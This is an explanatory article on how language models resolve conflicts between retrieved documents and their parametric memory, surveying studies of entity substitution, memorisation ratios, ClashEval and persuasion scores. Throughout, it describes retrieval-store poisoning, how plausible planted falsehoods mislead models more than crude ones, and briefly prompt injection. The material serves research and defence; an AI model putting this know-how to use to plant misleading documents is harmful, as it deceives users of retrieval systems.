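# When retrieved documents contradict what a language model knows, and how poisoned documents exploit it

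## What a language model remembers and what retrieval adds

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every word that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, called weights or parameters, until those probabilities fit a very large body of writing. Training also stores facts in the weights. Most models continue "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest", even when their input doesn't contain the answer. The facts that a model can state from its weights alone are called its parametric memory.

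The other source of facts is the context, the text the model receives at the time of the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. Google's AI Overviews and the search service Perplexity work this way.

A retrieved document often agrees with the model's memory or adds something missing from it. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that direct conflicts are rare in the text that systems retrieve in practice. When a conflict occurs, the answer can match only one source, and anyone who can place a document where the system will find it may be able to decide which one.

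### Why memory alone falls short

A language model's weights stop changing when training ends. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a recent example from men's football, in which Argentina were world champions from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A model that finished training before that final still has Argentina stored as the champion.

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) surveys three ways to update a language model and finds a drawback in each. Editing single facts in the weights can leave the model inconsistent about them. Further training on new text is expensive and can erase older knowledge. Retrieval avoids these problems because it leaves the weights unchanged, but this also means the old fact remains in the model alongside the newer one in the retrieved text.

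Language models also recall less about topics that were rare in their training text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) showed that models memorise facts about popular subjects better than facts about obscure ones, and that adding retrieved Wikipedia text helped the smaller models considerably. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to models' recall of scholarly references, as a function of the combined logarithms of the model's parameter count and the topic's presence in the training data. At the bottom of the curve, models fabricate references from a template. Recall climbs steadily in the middle and levels off at the top. The curve accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in data from 16 models.

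A model can also fail to recall a fact that is stored in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguished failures of storage from failures of recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually reproduce it when given the passage that leads up to it in the source article. It counted a fact as known only if the model could usually answer each of four free-standing questions about it, two in each direction. A model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, both released in 2025, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but such models failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly. Letting them reason before they answered cut the recall failures to 11 or 12 per cent.

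Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and almost as many, 94.5 per cent, from the least visited fifth, but its direct recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6 to 63.3 per cent. This is in slight tension with the older view that rare facts are simply absent from the weights, though both can be true if obscure scholarly references are rarer than most things with a Wikipedia page. Calderon and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to other kinds of text. The result does suggest that a retrieved document can help by supplying a fact that the weights lack or by cueing one that they already hold.

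### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave RAG its name and built a system whose parts are still recognisable. For its document store, they split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. Before the system took any queries, an encoder (a smaller neural network) converted each piece once into an embedding vector, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about.

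When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The retriever scores each document *d* against the question *q* by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products:

score(*q*, *d*) = f_Q(*q*) · f_D(*d*)

Here f_Q and f_D are the two encoders, trained so that passages that tend to contain answers to the question score high. The *k* highest-scoring documents form the top-k list; Lewis and colleagues used five or ten during training. The system joins these documents and the question into one piece of text, the prompt, and the language model continues it with an answer.

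Systems differ in how they combine several documents. The 2020 system ran the model on each document separately and weighted the results by the probability that the retriever gave to that document:

p(answer | *q*) ≈ Σ p(*d* | *q*) · p(answer | *q*, *d*)

The sum runs over the top *k* documents. In a made-up example, the retriever gives one document a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the model would answer "Spain" with probability 0.9 after reading the first and 0.2 after reading the second. The overall probability of "Spain" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler design, in which the model receives all *k* documents in a single prompt. How much each document counts then depends on what happens inside the model, not on a fixed formula.

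Suppose someone asks such a system which country holds the men's football World Cup, and the model finished training in 2025. From memory, the model would probably answer "Argentina". But the store contains a match report of the 2026 final. The report and the question concern the same subject, so their vectors lie close together. The report therefore enters the top-k, and the system adds it to the prompt along with the question. The model gives the correct answer, "Spain", only because the document overrode its memory.

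Suppose the same question is run with a different store, in which the page about the final states that Brazil beat Argentina. The retrieval score measures relevance, and neither encoder checks facts, so the false page, which describes the same event in much the same words, scores about as high as the true one did. The prompt again contains a passage and a question, and a model that treats this passage as it treated the first will answer "Brazil". Relying on memory would also produce a wrong answer, "Argentina". To answer "Spain", the system needs more information, such as a second document or details about who published the false page.

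Lewis and colleagues measured how much a model's answers depend on the document store. They listed 82 positions, such as "President of Peru", whose holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They then asked the same model, with the same weights, about these positions using a Wikipedia index from each date. With the 2016 index it named the 2016 leader 70 per cent of the time, and with the 2018 index it named the 2018 leader 68 per cent of the time. When the index and leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12 per cent (2018 index, 2016 leaders) and 4 per cent (2016 index, 2018 leaders). They presented this as an advantage, since people can correct a "human-writable" memory without retraining the model, though they acknowledged that no source of knowledge is likely ever to be entirely factual. It also means that anyone who can write to the store can change the model's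 answers.

A RAG system can draw on the model's memory even when it has retrieved documents, and can combine the two within a single phrase. On one set of questions, when no retrieved document contained the right answer, the 2020 system still gave it 11.8 per cent of the time. In another test, which involved writing quiz clues about Hemingway, the system used one document to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises* and then seemed to finish it from memory. The same underlying model completed the title correctly when given only the opening words and no documents.

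### Three kinds of conflict

The survey by Xu and colleagues sorts disagreements by where the two answers come from.

In a context-memory conflict, a document supports a different answer from the one in the model's parametric memory. Fouilhé and colleagues create a simple conflict by telling the model in the prompt that the capital of Poland is London and then asking it for the capital of Poland. Xu and colleagues trace such conflicts to two main causes. Either the world has changed since training, in which case the document is right, or the document contains misinformation, in which case memory is more likely to be right. The World Cup report is an example of the first cause, and the Polish capital is an example of the second.

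Documents can also conflict with each other. If a store holds match reports from both 2022 and 2026, the reports name two different world champions, and each was true when it was written. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) divides these conflicts into those of misinformation, inference, time, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. Several of these can arise without any false document, as when two sources describe the same event at different levels of detail or answer different readings of an ambiguous question. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) adds that sources may give differing accounts of little-known facts, more than one of which survives verification. A system that always looks for the single true document will make mistakes on such questions.

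The remaining possibility is that a model's memory contradicts itself. A model may give one founding date for a company when a user asks in English and another when the user asks in French, or change its answer when the user rewords the question. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, was inconsistent across rephrasings on 13 per cent of common-sense questions. They see contradictions in the training data as the root cause, which randomness in how models pick words then makes worse. Calderon and colleagues later found no significant effect of phrasing on overall accuracy in any of their 13 models, but they compared whole distributions of scores, so individual answers may still have flipped in both directions. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) points out that added context gives some control over a conflict between context and memory. A conflict within memory appears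 even with no document present, so there is nothing in the prompt to remove.

### Poisoned documents, errors and other attacks

A poisoned document is one that somebody plants so that a system will retrieve it and give a false answer of their choosing. The page about Brazil is poisoned if its author wrote it for that purpose, but it contains an honest error if a careless reporter mixed up two matches. The model receives the same words in either case. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information "regardless of intent", which covers both.

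Deliberate falsehoods pose a different risk from honest errors, which aren't aimed at a particular question and often appear alongside better sources. An attacker chooses the question, writes text that the retriever is likely to select, and can plant more than one document. The error rate of ordinary web pages is therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform under attack.

Poisoning training data is a separate threat, in which the attacker corrupts the text a model learns from, and thereby the weights of the language model or the retriever. Zou and colleagues note that this is hard to do when a system uses models that a large technology company has trained and released. A poisoned document in the retrieval store changes no weights. It affects answers only while it is in the store, and only for questions where the retriever selects it. Deleting it ends the attack, and is much less work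 than retraining a corrupted model.

Prompt injection plants an instruction in a document, such as to give a certain answer or disregard the operator's rules, whereas document poisoning plants a false claim. One page can do both, but the distinction matters a great deal for defence. A question-answering system rarely needs to follow instructions in the pages it retrieves, so developers can train models to ignore them and build filters to detect them. Zou and colleagues cite studies in which detectors caught injected instructions at very high rates with few false alarms. Developers can't train a model to ignore claims in the same way, because the system retrieves documents for the claims they contain.

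### When to believe a document

Saying that a model believes a document can mean only that it gives the document's answer as its own. Experiments can show when particular models believe a document under particular prompts. It is harder to settle when a model should believe one, a question Augenstein describes as underexplored. Xu and colleagues reject blind reliance on either the document or the model's memory. They also observe that the proposed remedies conflict, because some push models towards the context and others towards memory without a prior check of which one is wrong. One proposal in their survey is to report both answers and let the user choose.

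The kind of fact in question helps in judging a document that contradicts what the model knows. Augenstein divides facts into static ones, which have one answer, temporal ones, which change over time, and disputable ones, which depend on viewpoint. A document that gives London as the capital of Poland deserves more suspicion than one that names a new world champion. But this rule wouldn't catch the false page about Brazil, since the World Cup holder does change.

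## How researchers create and measure a conflict

To find out whether a model follows a document or its own memory, researchers ask it the same question twice. The first time, they give it no document and take its answer as a record of its parametric memory. The second time, they add a document that supports a different answer. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which applies this test to models that write code, classifies the second response as matching the memory, the document or neither.

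Studies that used some version of this test reached different conclusions. The 2025 survey *Conflicts in Texts* cites some that found models relying too heavily on memory and others that found them following the documents. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers built the contradicting documents, and some from how they had trained the models beforehand.

### Swapping the answer in a passage

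Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by entity substitution. They started with a question whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, and a passage that contains the answer. A program then replaced every mention of the answer with another entity, usually one of the same type. For example, it replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

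Entity substitution takes little effort, and with it researchers know exactly which two answers to look for. The altered passages are a little less grammatical than real ones. When the team graded samples by hand, the new answer fitted the passage grammatically in 84 per cent of ordinary swaps, compared with 98 per cent for the original answers.

Their main model was T5, a language model of that period, in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained it further on either Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, or NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. With each training question, they gave the model one retrieved passage, which might not contain the answer.

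Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that the model answered correctly with the unaltered passage. They never tested it without a passage, so some of the answers they attributed to memory may have come from the passage instead. To see what memory contributed, they compared questions from the training set with questions whose answers had never appeared there. *ConflictBank* (2024), a later test of 12 models, is stricter and keeps only questions that a model answers correctly both with and without a document.

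### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues summarised their results in a single number, the memorisation ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that match the original answer, and p_s is the share that match the substitute. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with altered passages. It gives the original answer to 20, the substitute to 60 and something else to the remaining 20. The ratio is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60) = 0.25.

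The calculation excludes the 20 other answers. A model that gave 10 original answers, 30 substitutes and 60 others would also score 0.25, though it would be much less reliable. Security researchers measure the effect of poisoned documents with the attack success rate, which divides by the total number of targeted questions. The first model's rate would be 60 per cent and the second's 30 per cent.

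These other answers were common in the 2021 tests. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of them from ordinary swaps and found that the model had made up 19, which appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, when an altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", which is Spanish for "the crazy chicken", the model answered "the oiled bird". Another eight of the 40 gave the original or the substitute in different words, so the strict matching rule missed them. Even a change that kept the meaning, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", produced unmatched answers at least 15 per cent of the time. Some of the instability therefore comes from rewording or scoring, without any contradiction.

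The ratio also counts only final answers. Augenstein describes an alternative, the "coherent persuasion score", which measures how strongly a context persuades the model.

### What the swaps showed

The T5 model trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20 per cent of the time and seldom gave the substitute more than half the time. The model trained on NewsQA gave the original answer up to 75 per cent of the time. Longpre and colleagues described this as over-reliance on memory. The effect was strongest for questions the model had seen in training. On Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5 per cent for those questions and 1.5 per cent for test questions whose answers had not appeared in training.

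On familiar questions the ratio rose with model size, from under 15 per cent in the smallest model to at least 50 per cent in the largest. Later work doesn't support this as a general rule. Kortukov and colleagues report that a 2023 test of GPT-3 models by Si and others used the same kind of swap and found that larger models changed their answers more often. Xie and colleagues, however, found that larger versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna were more likely to keep their answers.

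Longpre and colleagues also tried absurd swaps, such as a passage in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven. When a name replaced a date or a number, the ratio was at least 83 per cent on familiar questions. They suggested that such models might be partly robust to index poisoning, an attack with poisoned documents, when the planted answer is obviously false. This protection would be narrow, because the ratio was low on questions whose answers the model had not seen in training, and an attacker can choose a plausible falsehood.

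To reduce over-reliance, they added altered passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer. This cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent and raised accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9 to 40.0 per cent. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) still uses entity substitution to build training data for models that stay close to their documents. This method trains a model to repeat whatever the passage claims, so it probably also weakens any resistance to planted falsehoods.

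### Readers trained on many passages

A model that receives one passage is unlike most retrieval systems, which supply several. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the swap with up to 100 passages per question and changed the answer in all of them. Their main model, Fusion-in-Decoder, was a version of T5 with 770 million parameters. It encodes each passage separately alongside the question, then composes one answer from all of them. They tested it on Natural Questions and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and obtained these memorisation ratios:

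| Passages per question in training | Passages per question in the test | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

With 100 passages, the model almost always abandoned the original answer, which appears to contradict the 2021 result. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, attributes the low ratios to the volume of evidence in the prompt. The figures for Natural Questions suggest that training is the cause instead, because a model trained with 100 passages had a ratio of only 1.5 per cent even when tested with a single passage.

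The likely reason is that training teaches a model how far it can rely on retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, a single retrieved passage contained the correct answer 48.5 per cent of the time, so a model trained with one passage often had to answer from memory. A set of 100 passages contained it 88.7 per cent of the time, so copying usually worked. Longpre and colleagues had found the same pattern, with the ratio rising when they trained models on less relevant passages. The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest, although on TriviaQA the number of passages used in testing seems to matter too.

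Chen and colleagues also looked into where the remembered answers came from. With every passage for Natural Questions altered, the ratio was 4.1 per cent when the answer had appeared among the training questions and 0.5 per cent when it had not. They concluded that the memory effect came almost entirely from the last stage of training, in which the model practises answering questions. Both early studies therefore measured mainly the recall of practised answers, and are weaker evidence about facts that a model picks up from general text.

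A low memorisation ratio doesn't show that a model has understood its documents, either. In another test, Chen and colleagues changed sentences such as "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to say that the team did not win. When they negated every usable sentence in the 100 passages, the model still gave the original answer 71 per cent of the time. It seems to have picked out a date or name of the right type regardless of the rest of the sentence.

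Memory also had more influence when the documents disagreed. After Chen and colleagues altered a random half of the passages that contained the answer, the model gave the original answer for 52 per cent of the Natural Questions items and the substitute for 25 per cent. They warned that their low ratios would not carry over to models with much richer parametric memory, such as GPT-3.

### Counter-evidence written by a model

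Entity substitution changes the answer in a passage but leaves other details that point to the original. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence altered to say that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." A model that rejects such a sentence might still accept a false sentence whose details are consistent.

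To test this, Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write false evidence from scratch. They used eight models of that time, including the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and questions from two sets. PopQA asks about single facts, and StrategyQA asks true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model answered a question without documents and wrote down the background facts that supported its answer.
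2. The researchers chose a different answer, and ChatGPT wrote a passage in support of it.
3. A separate model checked that each passage really supported its answer. In a hand check of 200 cases it was right 99 per cent of the time.
4. The tested model read its own background passage and answered again. If its answer changed, the researchers dropped the question, since the memory was evidently not firm.

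One passage produced this way claims that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France. It cites the French government's official website and mentions a royal palace in the city.

The models often kept their remembered answers when given swapped passages, as in the 2021 study, but mostly gave them up when given the written passages. When two written passages were the only evidence, the memorisation ratio on PopQA was 3.7 per cent for ChatGPT and 8.9 per cent for GPT-4, and none of the eight models exceeded 15.8 per cent. The ratio varied more on StrategyQA, from 2.6 per cent for ChatGPT to 44.9 per cent for Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Xie and colleagues examined 50 of the cases in which a model had kept its answer, and attributed 34 of them to an ambiguous passage, a leading question or a common-sense fact that was hard to override.

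This comparison is stronger than one between separate studies because the same models received both kinds of passage. It shows that the way researchers build a conflict can reverse the result. It is less clear which feature of the written passages caused the reversal. They are more coherent, but may also cite authorities and add supporting details, as the passage about Néma does.

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a model that followed the contradicting passage was sometimes correcting a mistake rather than being deceived. GPT-4 answered 48.7 per cent of the PopQA questions wrongly from memory, and for questions like these the passage gave the true answer. Filtering also reduced the 14,267 PopQA questions to 9,544 for GPT-4 and only 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, so the results describe how models respond when well-made evidence contradicts a firm memory.

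The ratio also depends on what else is in the prompt. When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage for each answer, it rose on PopQA to 43.0 per cent for ChatGPT and 65.4 per cent for GPT-4. They called this confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with the model's existing answer.

### Real documents and wrong memories

Both kinds of artificial passage are usually false and contradict something the model remembers correctly. But people who add retrieval to a model usually hope that a true document will correct a wrong memory. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) designed their test around that case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*.

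The researchers first asked each model questions from six datasets without showing it any documents, and discarded the questions it got right. They also discarded questions where the model's wrong answer didn't contradict the document paired with the question, for instance because the answer was only too broad. For each remaining question, they showed the model a real passage that contained the correct answer. In one example, a model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the biographical passage gives the illness as cholera.

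The main results cover three open models from 2023: Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. They kept their wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 per cent of cases, depending on the model and question set. Kortukov and colleagues concluded that models rarely ignore a document that contradicts them, and that this behaviour isn't a significant problem in practice.

Reading errors were far more common than answers kept from memory. On average, Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer 1.6 per cent of the time, switched to the correct one 77.0 per cent and gave a different wrong answer 21.3 per cent. The memorisation ratio for these averages would be about 2 per cent and would not count the different wrong answers.

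Real documents may not be the only reason for the low figures. Kortukov and colleagues also used newer models than the 2021 study did, and they tested documents against wrong memories. A model's wrong answers may be less firmly fixed than its right ones, and unlike Xie and colleagues, they didn't check for firmness. They also assumed perfect retrieval, with one relevant passage that always contained the right answer. Their study is good evidence that a trustworthy document can correct a model, but it doesn't show how the same model would respond to a false document.

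Kortukov and colleagues then looked at the rare cases in which a model kept its wrong answer after reading the passage. Often the passage also contained that answer. For example, when asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, the model answered "Beyoncé" from memory. It gave the same answer after reading a passage that named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. Llama 2 7B was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep a wrong answer when the passage mentioned it. The researchers named this effect parametric bias.

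Two experiments tested whether models keep a wrong answer because the passage mentions it. In the first, researchers added the wrong answer to the prompt after the passage and labelled it as unrelated text. This raised the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept on Natural Questions from 1.4 to 12.5 per cent. In the second, they partly blanked out the wrong answer wherever it appeared in the passage. The models kept it slightly less often, but their accuracy either barely changed or fell, because they tended to give a different wrong answer. A mention can therefore prompt a model to repeat its mistake, but blanking out the mention doesn't fix the underlying weakness in reading.

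Kortukov and colleagues suggest that parametric bias may also help explain the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues found. A passage that supports the remembered answer also shows the model that answer. Xie and colleagues' multiple-choice questions did the same by listing it as an option, so their ratios may be somewhat higher than they would have been with open questions.

### Plausible falsehoods and newer models

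Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, compared plausible and implausible contradictions of the same fact. If a model answers that a boulder carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage says the planet's gravity formed them and the implausible one says a dance party did. In one test, they told GPT-5.2 (December 2025) to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. It was right 89.2 per cent of the time when the passage matched that knowledge, 71.8 per cent when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7 per cent when the passage contradicted it plausibly.

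The plausible passages came from existing datasets, while another model made the implausible ones by rewriting passages, so the two sets may also differ in style. Still, the gap is large and suggests that tests with crude swaps underestimate how much a well-chosen falsehood can mislead a model. It also leaves little of the protection against index poisoning that Longpre and colleagues had hoped for, because that protection depended on the planted answer being obviously false.

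Jeripity Venkata also attributes the difference between the 2021 and 2023 results to coherence, but overstates how large the difference is. He reports in the preprint that Longpre and colleagues' models kept their remembered answers about 47 per cent of the time. That figure seems to be the share of substitute answers that Chen and colleagues list for the 2021 study. They list the share of original answers as 17 per cent.

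The preprint's experiments are more useful because they cover recent models. Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA and placed one false sentence before each, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 per cent. A single sentence has no leftover details to reveal that it is false, so the result fits the coherence explanation. It also shows that models can repeat a falsehood without an elaborate supporting passage when nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. Chen and colleagues had expected models with richer memories to keep their own answers more often, but that did not happen here.

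In these trials, the conversation did not include the answer the model had given without the false sentence. When Jeripity Venkata kept that answer in the conversation and then presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed with it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 85.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0 per cent.

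## What makes a model follow the document or its memory

The same model can follow one false document but not another that differs by a single number. This seems to depend on how confident the model was in its own answer and how far the document's claim is from that answer. Researchers have also tested whether it matters how well known the subject is, how often the fact changes and how the text is written.

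### A test with graded falsehoods

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered true documents by varying amounts and recorded how often models still followed them. They had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each question came with an excerpt that answers it, such as an entry in a medical reference work or a news report from March 2024. For doses, records and news figures, the researchers replaced the true number with ten false ones in turn, ranging from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. They moved years by up to a century in either direction. They altered each name and place at three levels, so that "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" (slight), "Bilgorn Grevalle" (significant) or "Blob Lawnface" (comical).

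Six models answered each question from memory and then with an excerpt in the prompt. A model could pass a test made up only of false documents by ignoring documents altogether. Wu and colleagues therefore included the true excerpts too, which often contradicted a wrong memory. They defined an error rate for each situation, using "prior" to mean the answer from memory:

context bias = Pr[answer with document is wrong | document is wrong and memory is right]

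prior bias = Pr[answer with document is wrong | document is right and memory is wrong]

In their detailed results, they use slightly narrower definitions than these formulas. They count context bias only when the model gave the document's wrong answer, and prior bias only when it kept its own. They separately list answers that matched neither source.

| Model | Memory right, document wrong: followed document (context bias) | Memory right, document wrong: matched neither | Memory wrong, document right: followed document | Memory wrong, document right: kept memory (prior bias) |
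|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

The models differed much more in how often they followed false documents than in how often they followed true ones. Claude Opus and GPT-4o both followed the true documents about 90 per cent of the time, but Opus followed the false ones half as often as GPT-4o. A model can therefore reject more false documents without rejecting more true ones.

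The abstract of *ClashEval* says that models override correct knowledge "over 60%" of the time, but this holds only for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The text also gives Opus a context bias of 15.7 per cent, half the 31.3 per cent in the detailed results. The same halving appears for all six models and for prior bias as well, so the lower figures seem to be shares of both situations pooled. The higher figure is the one that fits the definition. Neither figure can be used to estimate how often Opus goes wrong in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately included an unusually high share of false documents.

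### How far the claim lies from the remembered answer

One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults. The reference answer is 30 mg, and GPT-4o's answer from memory was 20 mg. It answered 30 mg when the document listed 30 mg and 45 mg when the document listed 45 mg, but it returned to 20 mg when the document listed 300 mg.

GPT-4o's rejection of the 300 mg document fits the general pattern in *ClashEval*, where models followed a document less often the further its claim was from the truth or from their own answer. At the same distance, Opus followed false documents 30 per cent less than GPT-4o did. But distance can't fully explain which documents GPT-4o rejected, because it also rejected one that gave 12 mg, which is closer to 20 mg than the 45 mg it accepted. The dose GPT-4o remembered was also wrong, so it gave a wrong answer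 whether it rejected the 300 mg document or accepted the 45 mg one.

Models also tolerated larger errors in some domains than in others. GPT-4o accepted an Olympic speed-skating time ten times as long as the one it remembered. But the test's own reference answer to that question, 49.45 seconds for 10,000 metres, must be wrong, because it would require a speed of more than 700 kilometres an hour.

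A document containing an absurd answer sometimes led GPT-4o to the correct one. From memory, the model named the wrong partner for the tennis player Whitney Jones at a 2007 tournament. When the document gave the partner as "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it correctly answered "Sandy Gumulya". The garbled name may have cued a fact that the model had stored but failed to recall.

### How confident the model was

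Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer when it had no document. They did this for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, which make these probabilities available. In all six domains, the models followed documents less often when they had been more confident. The slope of the fitted line ranged from −0.10 to −0.45. At −0.45, a model would be 18 percentage points less likely to follow the document when its remembered answer had a probability of 0.9 than when it had a probability of 0.5.

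A model can be confident in a wrong memory. GPT-4o gave its answers to the drug questions an average probability of 0.82, but only 57.8 per cent of them were right. Llama-3 averaged 0.73 across all domains and was right 22.8 per cent of the time. Confidence helps a model resist a false document, but it can also make the model keep a wrong answer when the document is correct.

Even so, Wu and colleagues found that a model's confidence could help to choose between its remembered answer and its document-based one. In their token-probability correction, the model answers once without the document and once with it, and a program keeps the answer with the higher average word probability. Because the two kinds of answer have very different spreads of probabilities, they then developed a calibrated version, which ranks each answer among others of its own kind and compares the ranks. For example,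 a remembered answer with a probability of 0.80 might rank above 75 per cent of remembered answers, while a document-based answer with a probability of 0.95 ranks above only 40 per cent of document-based answers. The original method would keep the document-based answer, but the calibrated version would keep the remembered one.

The simple rule raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 69.3 per cent, and the calibrated rule raised it to 75.4 per cent. The calibrated rule also cut the pooled context bias from 30.4 to 10.7 per cent, but raised the pooled prior bias from 2.1 to 8.5 per cent. These pooled figures appear to be half the true rates. If so, under the calibrated rule GPT-4o followed about 21 per cent of the false documents, down from about 61 per cent, and rejected about 17 per cent of the true ones, up from about 4 per cent.

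Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the document is wrong. The accuracy figures weight false and true documents equally. By a rough calculation from the rates above, the calibrated rule would help GPT-4o only if the document were wrong in at least a quarter of the conflicts where one source is right. A system that mainly retrieves recent, reliable pages to replace outdated memories could become less accurate under this rule.

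### How familiar the subject is

Since models remember famous subjects better than obscure ones, a document should sway them less on famous subjects. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, tested this with two scores that don't require anyone to label an answer as right or wrong. The persuasion score measures how much a document *c* changes the probabilities of all possible answers *a* to a question *q*:

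ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σ p(*a* | *c*, *q*) · log [ p(*a* | *c*, *q*) / p(*a* | *q*) ]

Here p(*a* | *c*, *q*) is the probability of answer *a* when document *c* precedes question *q*, and p(*a* | *q*) is the answer's probability without that particular document, formally an average over all the documents that might come first. The sum runs over all answers, and a document that changes none of their probabilities scores zero.

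Suppose a model gives "Ljubljana" a probability of 0.9 and "Oz" 0.1 as the capital of Slovenia, and a document changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. If the model had started at 0.5 for each and ended at the same probabilities, the score would be only about 0.19. A document that strengthens the existing answer also scores above zero, so a high score doesn't by itself mean that the model changed its mind.

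The susceptibility score belongs to the question instead of the document. It is the average persuasion score over possible documents, weighted by how likely each one is:

χ(*q*) = Σ p(*c*) · ψ(*c*, *q*)

Du and colleagues computed both scores for six Pythia models, which are open research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 122 kinds of question, such as what the official language of a place is, and posed each kind for 50 real names and 50 invented ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, susceptibility was significantly lower for real names in 73 of the 122 kinds when the question was open-ended, and in 61 when it was yes-or-no. Susceptibility also fell as a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Answers about very familiar subjects were rarely easy to sway, while those about obscure subjects could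 be easy or hard to sway.

Fouilhé and colleagues looked for the same effect by giving 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families false statements about the capitals of 218 countries. Seventeen of the models clearly kept the true capital more often for countries that people write about more. The effect disappeared in two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. This may be because models trained on far more text store even rare facts firmly, or because the researchers' general word-frequency list is a poor match for Qwen3's training data.

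Jeripity Venkata sorted the 450 questions in his 2026 preprint by how often people visit the subject's Wikipedia page. He distinguishes three situations, or "regimes": the false document appears alone, it competes with an answer the model has already given, or the instructions say which source to use. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence in the first two regimes, for the least and most visited thirds of the subjects.

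| Model | Document alone: obscure | Document alone: well known | After the model's own answer: obscure | After the model's own answer: well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
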